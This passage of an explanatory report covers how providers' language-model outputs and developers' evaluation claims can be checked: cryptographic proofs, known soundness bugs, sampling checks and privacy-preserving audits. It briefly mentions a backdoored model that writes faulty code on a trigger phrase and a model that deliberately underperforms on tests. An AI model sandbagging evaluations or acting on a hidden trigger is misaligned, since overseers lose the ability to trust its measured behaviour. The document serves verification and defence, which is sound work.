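| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One pass, probably over 32 tokens | Server processor | 0.68 |
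| DeepProve | GPT-2 | A whole generated text | Server processor | 0.34 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Each generated token, in a 512-token test | Server processor | 0.30 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One text of about 16,000 tokens | H100 GPU | 0.019 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Prompt and whole answer, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 stretches of 1,024 tokens | H100 GPU | 0.009 |

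The figures for all but Sable and FlashProve come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that security levels and number formats also differ. zkLLM took slightly longer per token than zkAgent, but it ran on a GPU and its model was about a hundred times larger. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Some of that difference comes from Sable's much newer GPU, and zkLLM's proofs also kept the weights secret.

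Per parameter used, FlashProve on Maverick and Sable on Qwen2.5-32B take about the same time. FlashProve is more than twice as fast overall, but each token in Maverick passes through only about half as many parameters. FlashProve also hides the weights, while Sable checks the random choices and the ending of the answer and handles texts 16 times as long. When Solberg ran Sable on a mixture of experts, Sable took 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve per parameter used.

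The stated overheads are also hard to compare, because the same proof has a lower overhead when the ordinary program is slower. Sable's overhead of 41 to 50 times is relative to Solberg's own serving software for the integer model, while FlashProve's 72 to 94 times is relative to a commercial-grade program that many engineers have optimised.

The code for Sable and FlashProve is public, so outsiders can repeat their measurements. Attestable's developers reported 53 tokens per second in what they called alpha benchmarks. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, as of 12 August 2026 they had released nothing that would let others repeat the test and had not said which proof system they used. Outsiders therefore could not assess the proof system's soundness.

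### What a proved answer shows

A valid Sable proof shows that the committed integer model produces exactly this answer from this prompt and random value. Like any proof of a computation, it does not show that the answer is true or safe. If somebody has secretly trained the model to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears, the provider can produce a valid proof for that output as easily as for any other.

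Proofs would be more useful to people who have already tested the model. Constantin mentions that independent evaluators could confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive, and that customers of routing services could check that they got the model they paid for. But the evaluators would have to test the integer version. In the Wikipedia tests, it ranks a different token first than the original model does at roughly 7 to 14 per cent of positions, so a safety test of the original may not apply to it.

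## How can a cryptographic proof system accept a false claim?

A proof system can accept a false claim if its equations describe the wrong computation, if the prover can influence the random challenges, if a mathematical assumption fails, or if the verifier checks the proof against the wrong data. Faulty equations account for most of the known flaws. *What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger, Theodore and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities that auditors and developers had reported in SNARK systems since 2018. Of these, 124 could let a prover convince a verifier of something false, and 99 were in circuits, the equations written for particular computations. Many of the reports came without a working attack, so the count is a better measure of what auditors find than of how much anyone could have stolen.

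### Equations that allow too much

A developer has to tell the prover's software how to compute each value, and also write equations that only the correct value satisfies. If an equation is missing or too weak, an honest prover still gets the right answer, so ordinary tests pass. Suppose a program takes the square root of 9, and the equations require only that the result s satisfies s × s = 9. If the proof system uses arithmetic modulo 11, s = 3 works, but so does s = 8, because 64 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. A dishonest prover could use 8 and produce a valid proof of a wrong result. Requiring s to lie between 0 and 5 would prevent this.

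Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 left the prover too much freedom. The most common causes were mistakes in translating a program's logic into equations (32 cases) and unrestricted inputs (25).

In a zkVM, one such mistake can affect every program that uses the faulty instruction. In June 2025 the zkVM developer RISC Zero fixed a missing equation that affected any instruction using three registers, according to L2BEAT, which tracks blockchain networks. A month earlier, the Scroll network had made an emergency upgrade because of a bug in OpenVM. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) describes a flaw in SP1's recursion, the step that proves that other proofs are valid. A prover could turn a proof that the ordinary verifier would reject into a recursive proof. The equations used row counts in one place and running totals in another without checking that they agreed, according to Positive Technologies'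 *PT-2026-32612* (2026). Succinct fixed the flaw in SP1 version 6.1.0.

Wrap-around is a particular danger with language models. In Sable, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of p, so multiplying it by four can take it past p. One of Sable's checks, which stops the prover from rounding a row more coarsely than necessary, would have multiplied such a sum by four, so Solberg divided the whole inequality by four instead. In a test on a small model, the original inequality would have accepted a forgery that changed every generated token.

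Another check expresses a row's sum of squares as a whole number from 16,384 to 65,535 times a power of two. For a sum of 130,050, the correct answer is 32,512 × 4, with a remainder of 2. But 130,050 × 2¹⁴ equals p + 32,767, which wraps around to 32,767. Without a further limit, a prover could therefore claim a sum of 32,767/2¹⁴, or about 2. The model would treat the row's entries as about 255 times smaller than they are. Sable now limits the numbers a prover may scale up this way, and Solberg gives a proof that none of its equations can wrap and that each step has only one valid result.

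Not every system has such a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) presents a prover for selected parts of a language model's computation. The prover's equations for normalization accept a range of values, and Lim and Yong have not shown that every value in the range leads to the same tokens.

Testing helps, but a test for soundness has to imitate a dishonest prover, which is harder than running ordinary programs. The auditing company zkSecurity tested zkVMs with an automated tool and found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. It classed them as completeness or correctness problems. The only soundness flaw the tool found was a known one in RISC Zero's system.

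### Challenges that a prover can steer

In a Fiat–Shamir proof, a developer who leaves a value out of the hash lets the prover choose that value after seeing the challenges.

In *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, Sun (2026) reports such a mistake in the system that protects Starknet, a blockchain network holding about $400 million. The system's verifier adds up totals from different parts of a lookup proof and requires their sum to be zero. One total was missing from the hash, so if a false computation made the other totals add up to 7, the prover could set the missing one to −7. The AI auditor, built by OpenVM's developer Axiom, forged a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. Only an authorised prover can submit proofs to Starknet, so an outsider could not have used the flaw. StarkWare, which develops the system, fixed it soon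 after Axiom's report.

Hashing every message does not prevent false proofs for every circuit. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a standard system that combines GKR with a commitment. The small GKR circuit described earlier has outputs 36 and 6, and its output polynomial equals −24 at the challenge 2. The false outputs 38 and 7 give the polynomial 38 − 31X, which also equals −24 at 2. A prover who claimed 38 and 7 would therefore succeed if the challenge were 2, but normally cannot arrange that, because the challenge depends on the claim.

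A hash function is a public program, however, so a circuit can compute it too. The researchers built a circuit that computes the challenge a false claim will produce, then adjusts its real outputs to agree with the claim at that one point. The prover can then follow the rest of the protocol honestly. The attack works for any hash function. The researchers also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same results but lets an attacker prove any output they choose.

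The attacker needs a specially built circuit, so a service that accepts circuits from strangers is more exposed than a verifier who insists on a fixed circuit for a known model. A developer can't prevent the attack just by choosing a better standard hash function, but can use a hash that needs more successive steps than the circuit can perform, or reject circuits that can compute the hash. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed combining Fiat–Shamir with a new kind of proof of work, a puzzle that takes a set amount of computing to solve. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier calls the attack exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks.

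### Assumptions that can fail

#### Setup secrets

Groth16 needs a secret setup for every circuit. In February 2026, someone stole about $5,000 from Veil, a private payment service whose developers had skipped the second phase of that setup. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* calls this the first known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge protocol.

Groth16's verifier combines a value computed from the claim with a value supplied by the prover. It multiplies the first by γ and the second by δ, two secret numbers that it has only in disguised form. After a proper setup, the prover doesn't know how γ and δ are related, so it can't choose its value to cancel the one from the claim. Skipping the second phase of the setup left γ and δ equal. The prover could then cancel the claim's value, and the verifier would accept any claim.

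The same mistake turned up days later in Foom, a much larger lottery service. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reported that attackers had drained $2.26 million before well-meaning hackers stepped in. zkSecurity, which had an employee involved in the case, says websites were wrong to call it an attack. The company still knew of no malicious theft of a million dollars or more from such a protocol.

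Anyone can detect this mistake by comparing the published forms of γ and δ. It is much harder to tell whether somebody kept a secret used in the setup. Lim and Yong generated their setup locally to measure speed, and they warn that anyone who does this may be able to forge proofs. A real service would need a joint setup.

#### How many spot checks are enough

Designers of hash-based proofs must decide how many entries of the prover's list to check. Many relied on conjectures about how far a bad list must be from every valid one. If the list has twice as many entries as the polynomial has coefficients, then under the most optimistic conjectures a cheating prover would pass each check about half the time. The best-known proven bound puts the chance near √½, or 71 per cent, so the same assurance takes about twice as many checks.

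In November 2025 several researchers, including Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, disproved the strongest versions of these conjectures. Their results gave no practical way to forge proofs in existing systems, but designers could no longer use those versions to justify their settings. The following month the Ethereum Foundation asked zkVM developers to reach 128 bits of proven security by the end of 2026.

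Sable already uses proven bounds. It makes 153 checks, each of which a cheat survives with probability at most about 0.717:

0.717¹⁵³ ≈ 2⁻⁷³

A proof of work requires about 2³⁰ hash computations for every attempt, which brings the total to about 103 bits. Under the conjecture, about 74 checks would have been enough, but the proven security would then be only about 65 bits. The additional checks make the proof larger, and the data opened for all 153 takes up 76 of its 134.8 mebibytes. Solberg still had to combine several theorems, because no published one covers exactly how Sable batches and folds its lists.

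#### The December 2026 findings

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use.

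The public therefore cannot tell whether the findings affect any proof system or attestation. The table shows only what each kind of evidence relies on.

| Evidence | Relies on |
|---|---|
| Groth16, the usual form of PLONK, zkLLM, Lim and Yong's prover | Elliptic curves |
| STARKs, Sable, FlashProve | Hash functions |
| A hash-based proof wrapped in Groth16 | Both |
| Standard attestations from Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, AWS Nitro and NVIDIA GPUs | Elliptic-curve signatures, with hashes for the measurements |

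AMD also uses RSA, an older signature method, in the certificates that authenticate its chips' keys. If elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, a hash-based proof wrapped in Groth16 would fail too. Even an unwrapped proof can depend on signatures indirectly. For example, a customer who downloads the model's commitment from a website relies on the site's certificate to know that the commitment is genuine.

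### Checking against the wrong data

A verifier has to get some values, such as a commitment to the model or a key that describes the circuit, from a source it trusts. If the verifier takes these values from the prover without checking them, the prover can choose which claim to prove.

OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes this mistake in the software behind Dusk, a blockchain network with a market value of about $60 million. Each proof contained four numbers that determined which equations applied at a random point. The verifier never checked these numbers against the commitments in its own key, so a dishonest prover could bypass every rule for a transaction and create unlimited coins. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* reports a related flaw in Jolt, whose verifier accepted an intermediate value without checking that it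 came from the polynomial the prover had just sent. A prover could therefore join two proofs, each consistent on its own, into one that was false as a whole.

In 2025 the software company LambdaClass disclosed that a missing verification step had combined with another flaw in version 3 of Succinct's SP1. According to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*, Succinct patched it before any funds were at risk. The company had told its customers through GitHub and Telegram, but critics wanted it to be more open.

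Even a bug-free verifier can check a proof against a commitment to the wrong model. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment fixes particular weights, not a product name, so someone the customer trusts has to confirm which weights belong to the product. That person also has to fix the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the normalization settings and the rule for choosing tokens, because changing any of them can change the answer.

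Sable's guarantee against wrap-around assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for a public model by recomputing the commitment, but outsiders can't do so for a secret one. If a company committed to secret weights outside that range, its proofs could be accepted for computations that the model never performed. A separate proof, made once for each model, could show that all the weights are in range. Solberg estimates that this proof would need about 33 billion lookups, less than a twentieth of the number needed to prove one 16,384-token request, but has not built it.

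### What machine-checked proofs cover

Developers increasingly use Lean to prove that their equations are right. In October 2025, Succinct and the software company Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 Hypercube, covering 62 processor instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines what they had proved. Each theorem covers a single step. It shows that if the equations hold and the machine starts in the stated condition, the instruction has the effect the RISC-V standard requires.

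The theorems do not show that the steps fit together, that memory returns the value last written to it, or that certain lookup tables are correct. They also rest on four assumptions that the developers did not prove, for example that one of SP1's optional memory features is switched off. Many theorems have their own conditions, and one of these hid a bug. When a program jumps to a calculated address, RISC-V requires the processor to set the address's last bit to zero, but SP1 did not do this. The theorem for that instruction assumed that the address was already a multiple of four.

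SP1 passed 62 of the 64 standard RISC-V tests. One failure revealed the jump bug, and the other involved an instruction that SP1 had never supported. The bug makes some correct runs impossible to prove, but it doesn't let anyone prove a false claim. Compilers almost never produce such addresses, so the practical effect is probably small.

The recursion flaw of April 2026 was more serious, and the instruction theorems did not cover it. Starknet's developers had also verified some of their circuits in Lean, and zkSecurity had audited the system in 2025. The missing value in the hash came from a reorganisation of the verifier's code eleven months after the version zkSecurity had reviewed. A machine-checked proof or an audit applies to one version of the code, so developers would have to repeat the check after every change to the parts it covers.

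## When is it enough to re-run or sample the work?

Re-running the work is enough when at least one honest party does it and the customer can wait for a possible objection, while sampling is enough when a dishonest provider would have to cheat often to profit. Neither method needs a special chip, and sampling can take far less computation than a full cryptographic proof. With language models, however, the checker also has to distinguish cheating from differences caused by rounding.

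### Finding the disputed step

Suppose a customer gives the same program to two servers and gets two different answers. At least one is wrong, but the customer doesn't have the computing power to run the whole program to find out which. In 2013 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described a solution called refereed delegation.

Each server records the program's state, meaning the contents of its memory, after every step and commits to each state with a hash. The servers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. A referee, who can be the customer, asks both for the hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first. With eight steps, the search might go like this:

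| Round | State requested | Servers' hashes | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 4 | Match | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | After step 6 | Differ | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | After step 5 | Match | 6 |

The referee then runs only step 6. Each round halves the search, so a program with 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion) takes 40 rounds, and the referee still re-runs only one step. If each hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the memory, the servers can reveal and prove just the values that the disputed step reads.

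An honest server always wins a dispute, because any state that both servers agree on must be the true one, and only the true next state matches the referee's run. But if both servers return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it.

Optimistic systems don't need the second server. One server publishes a result, usually with a deposit, and anyone who has re-run the work can dispute it within a fixed period. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) names Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for Ethereum, as users of this method. The result isn't final until the period ends, and that period must be long enough for a watcher to repeat the work and object.

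Re-running or sampling the work also requires someone honest to do the checking. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, point out that servers are usually honest, so a paid checker can collect its fee by reporting "correct" without checking anything. In their system, each checker first commits to the intermediate values it computed. It must then reveal a randomly chosen subset of them, and it loses its deposit if it can't produce the right values.

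### Why honest runs differ

The search by halves works only if two honest servers get identical states. Ordinary language models often don't meet this condition, because the order in which the GPU adds numbers affects the rounding. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that this order changes mainly because the number of requests the GPU handles in one batch varies with the server's load.

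Other people's requests can change the rounding in a user's answer, because they can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GPU handling one request splits a sum between two of its processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough work without splitting any sums, so it computes a + b + c + d from left to right.

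*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model that always chose its top-ranked token, and got 80 different answers. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a smaller model's answers with and without batching. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

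Thinking Machines then rewrote the GPU's programs to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. After this change, all 1,000 runs gave identical answers, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). But the rewritten programs are slower. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a batch of eleven requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to 415 tokens per second.

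Newer systems recover much of the speed. LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, replays them in groups of fixed size and discards any that don't match. CoRun pads every batch to the same size while generating text, so the GPU's ordinary programs keep the same order of operations. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the rewritten programs and 32.6 with CoRun.

CoRun guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same division of the model among GPUs. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduler and its store of earlier results must also supply identical inputs. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two GPU programs can each give repeatable results and still differ from each other. Two servers could use an identical setup and settle disputes by repeatedly halving the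 disputed computation, or they could run an integer model such as Sable's. A customer with different GPUs needs a check that tolerates rounding differences.

### Fingerprints of a model at work

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes between its layers. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. The provider then encodes their positions and values as a polynomial. With only two activations, 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5, the polynomial would be 3 + 2x, and the provider would send the numbers 3 and 2. The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes for each 32 tokens.

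The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. Each floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much. Honest runs with different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents, and using another model changed at least 125.

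Checking a text takes fewer computing resources than generating it because the verifier can process the whole text at once. Wang and colleagues say such a check uses about 1 per cent of the resources needed for generation, while Karvonen and colleagues say processing a known text is often only three to five times faster in practice. A busy server generates many answers together, which probably explains much of the difference.

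*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with text generated on strangers' computers. The project used TOPLOC to check the text, paid for valid work and penalised invalid work.

Ong and colleagues say that small changes to a prompt or slight further training are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit arithmetic is hard to distinguish from 16-bit arithmetic. TOPLOC also can't show that the advertised model wrote the answer, because a provider could have a cheaper model write it, run the advertised model once over the finished text and send a valid fingerprint.

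DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks the choice of tokens. The provider and the verifier share a seed, a number from which both generate the same random values. For each candidate token, they calculate

score = model's score + temperature × random value

and the highest total wins. The temperature sets how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the temperature is 1, the model gives "blue" 2.0 and "grey" 1.5, and the random values are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should return "grey". If it returns "blue", the verifier records a gap of 0.3. Rounding normally changes the winner only when two totals are nearly tied, so honest providers produce few gaps, and mostly small ones.

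In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from one with its weights reduced to 4 bits. A temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect on one model when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. A single token rarely gives enough evidence to decide whether a provider cheated, so the method is better at catching a provider that cheats consistently than one that changes a single word.

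Both methods require the verifier to have the model and to read the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid running the model for each check, by hiding three test tokens among the user's own. The user compares the model's scores for the test tokens with a list that a trusted party calculated in advance. Rounding by an honest provider changed these scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. The test works only if the provider can't tell which tokens are the test tokens, so the provider has to compute on hidden data, which is slow.

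### One random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all of the model's activations in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random value from the model's output and asks the provider to open it, along with the activations and weights that produced it. After checking the calculation, the verifier picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, repeating this until it reaches the input.

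Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run, about 67,000 times as long. The sampled check also takes the verifier less time, 12 milliseconds instead of 2.36 seconds. But the provider has to send 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and the check reveals some of the model's weights, which zkLLM keeps secret.

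The two methods differ much more in what they guarantee. zkLLM covers every step, while the sampled check relies on a statistical assumption called trace separation: if two models give very different outputs, their activations also differ in so many places that a random path will probably expose the substitution. Anchuri and colleagues tested this with the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the base model it came from. Although the two had similar weights, their activations differed measurably in every block of layers, and most in the last ones. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would fit the right model, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. These results suggest that simple substitution is hard to hide, though a more sophisticated forgery might still succeed.

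The assumption doesn't cover a provider that runs the right model and then changes one number. One path has at most a 1 in N chance of catching a single false value, where N is the number of values in the widest layer. Llama-2 gives a final score to each of 32,000 possible tokens. A provider could raise one token's score so that it is chosen, and a path that starts from a random score would expose this only about once in 32,000 requests. The paper leaves protection against such attacks on language models as an open problem.

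A check that allows for rounding at each layer has another weakness. Lim and Yong cite a 2026 result by Or Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer can steer the final output. The check can therefore accept a wrong answer even if every layer is within the allowed error.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

If a provider falsifies a fraction f of its answers and a customer checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

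1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of results are falsified and 300 are checked at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified result is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction falsified and hardly at all on how many requests the provider serves.

| Share of answers falsified | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
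| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

Catching one false answer doesn't correct the others. If the provider served a million requests and falsified 1 per cent, about 10,000 answers were false, and the 300 checks would typically find three of them. The checks must also be very reliable. If a check wrongly rejects one honest answer in 1,000, then 300 checks of an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

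Sampling within a single answer works less well. If a model has 80 layers and the provider has falsified one, checking eight random layers has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires checking 76 layers, which is almost as much work as re-running all 80.

Checking a sample of steps can miss a false result even when every sampled step is correct. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that adds up the first ten prime numbers, which total 129. Random checks of the primes will eventually catch a lazy server that guesses some of them, but a dishonest server can calculate all ten correctly, pass every check and still report 130. To catch the dishonest server, the verifier sometimes has to repeat the whole task and compare the totals.

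### An audit of a 70-billion-parameter model

Lim and Yong combine sampling with cryptographic proofs. The provider divides the model's computation into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves that it correctly ran the chunks that handle the prompt and the answer, plus a random selection of the rest. In their test, they divided Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, into 163 chunks, and the provider proved the first, the last and three of the other 161.

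If one of the 161 is false, one audit has a 3/161, or 1.9 per cent, chance of catching it. A 50 per cent chance would take 37 independent audits of the same fault, and a 95 per cent chance would take 160. For a single request, the proof gives little assurance about the middle of the model.

A provider that wants to save money is easier to catch because it has to falsify many chunks, since each one saves hardly any computing. If it falsified 80 of the 161 chunks, three samples would expose it about 88 per cent of the time. But a provider that wants to change one particular answer may need to falsify only one or two chunks, and doesn't mind doing the rest honestly.

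If a hash of the provider's own commitments determines which chunks are checked, as in an ordinary Fiat–Shamir proof, the provider can keep making new commitments until the check misses the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With the 70B settings, the first attempt would usually succeed. The random choice therefore has to come from a source the provider doesn't control, after the provider has committed, and the provider must be limited to one commitment per request.

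Sampling made the proof practical, but the whole process was still slow. Running the integer version of the model took about 13.5 hours, even though the test allowed at most eight tokens. Committing to the values and proving five chunks then took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. On a much smaller model, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22 per cent of the time needed to prove them all. Proving several requests together reduces the work per request, but they share one random selection, so twelve requests in one proof count as a single audit.

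### Testing from outside

A customer can also test a service without its cooperation by sending it prompts and studying the answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe two tests. Model Equality Testing collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses statistics to judge whether both sets could have come from the same source. A rank-based test draws one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among the others by the probability that the trusted copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank should occur about equally often.

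Such tests can reveal large differences. When Moonshot AI compared versions of its Kimi K2 model served by different companies, some scored only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of how closely their use of software tools matched that of a reference version. Model Equality Testing needs only a model's answers, so a customer could also use it to compare a reseller's version of a secret model with the developer's own service.

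These tests can't verify any single answer with certainty, because a model that picks words at random can give many acceptable ones. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send them to the proper model and everything else to a cheaper one. DiFR makes this kind of cheating harder, because the shared seed almost completely determines the answer and the verifier can check ordinary requests afterwards. But it requires the provider to use the agreed seed.

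### When a penalty is enough

A provider that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. The chance of getting caught in the 70B test was 1.9 per cent, so the penalty would have to be about 54 times the gain, or 537 times if the customer audits only one request in ten.

Suppose a provider saves one cent per answer by using a cheaper model. Even at a detection rate of 1.9 per cent, a penalty of 54 cents for each false answer is enough to deter it, and losing a regular customer may be penalty enough. Because the provider has to cheat on many requests to earn much, a few hundred checks will probably catch it. Most people who buy access to an open model are in this situation, and TOPLOC or DiFR would give them useful protection at low cost, provided someone they trust can run the model.

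Now suppose that one false result lets a thief take $10 million. The penalty would have to exceed $537 million, and the thief would have to be unable to disappear before paying it. Penalties also don't help a patient who has already acted on a falsified diagnosis. In such cases, the customer needs a check that covers every step, and needs it before acting on the result. Refereed delegation provides one if the customer can wait and trusts that someone honest is repeating the work. Otherwise, the customer needs a full proof.

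## Can outsiders check an AI developer's claims without seeing its secrets?

Outsiders can already check a model's test score without seeing the model, and two organisations did so in August 2026 with a commercial model from Google. Nobody can yet check in this way whether a developer applies its safeguards to every use of a model, or how it trained a leading model. Those claims cover everything a developer's computers do over weeks or months, while an attestation or a proof covers one program or one run.

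Both the developer and the auditor have secrets to protect in an audit. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), so developers guard the weights closely. Auditors need to hide their test questions, because a developer that has the questions can train a model on the answers.

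### "This model got this score on your test"

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a procedure that keeps the weights from the auditor and the test from the developer. It runs inside TEEs and has three steps:

1. Preparation. If the model is too large for the protected machine, the developer sends it in encrypted form to a TEE that makes a quantized version. The TEE signs a statement that the smaller model came from the larger one.
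2. Audit. A new TEE attests to its software and to a fresh public key. Using that key, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and the program that marks the answers. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps both parties' code from tampering with the rest of the machine. It then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
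3. Use. The TEE that serves customers loads a model only if its hash matches the logged one. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement that links the model, its score, the prompt and the answer.

Without the last step, a developer could have a cautious model tested and then serve a different one.

The score has to leave the protected machine, so a dishonest auditor might write a marking program that hides pieces of the weights in the score. Very little would fit, because a score between 0 and 500 carries about 9 bits of information, while eight billion weights of 4 bits each take up 32 billion bits.

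Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic language. The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU. At rental prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the 12 cents they cost on the GPU. The missing GPU accounted for most of that ratio. The same work on an ordinary processor without an enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times the GPU price, and the enclave slightly more than doubled that.

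The smaller model also did worse, getting 51.4 per cent of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version. The statement from the preparation step shows where the smaller model came from, but not that the original would have scored the same. A confidential GPU could test the original directly, and such GPUs now run far larger models with much less slowdown.

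Users of the prototype also have to trust AWS. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, which would make a score harder to forge. But each platform would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unpublished prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on GPUs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, but only with GPT-2 and public questions. Google DeepMind (2026) says the arrangement stops developers from later using the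 prompts to prepare models for the test. But the enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on them to hide the prompts from the company that controlled the hardware.

A SNARK can prove a score without trusted hardware. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, have the auditor first choose a measure of performance. The developer then commits to the weights, and only after that does the auditor reveal the test text S. Finally, the developer proves that

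v = L(f(θ, S))

where θ stands for the weights, f for the model, L for the chosen measure and v for the result. The usual measure is how badly the model predicts the text. If it gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to the two words that actually come next, L is −ln(1/2) − ln(1/4), or about 2.08. A better model would get a lower number. The developer can't tune the model to the test, because it has to commit to the weights before seeing S.

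Liang and colleagues report that proving a computation on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They got these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof of a real model might take longer. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 500 questions of that length would take about 18 hours.

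With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker, but the developer has to read the questions to produce the proof. The auditor can therefore use each question only once, and may not want to share some questions, such as detailed ones about making pathogens. A TEE is better for a secret test, and a proof is better if the auditor distrusts the hardware and can keep writing new questions.

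An attested or proved score can still mislead if the model deliberately underperforms on tests. Developers can also refuse to take part. Ticong (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### "Every use of this model passes through these safeguards"

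*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes adapting the private AI services that companies already sell. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, but it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

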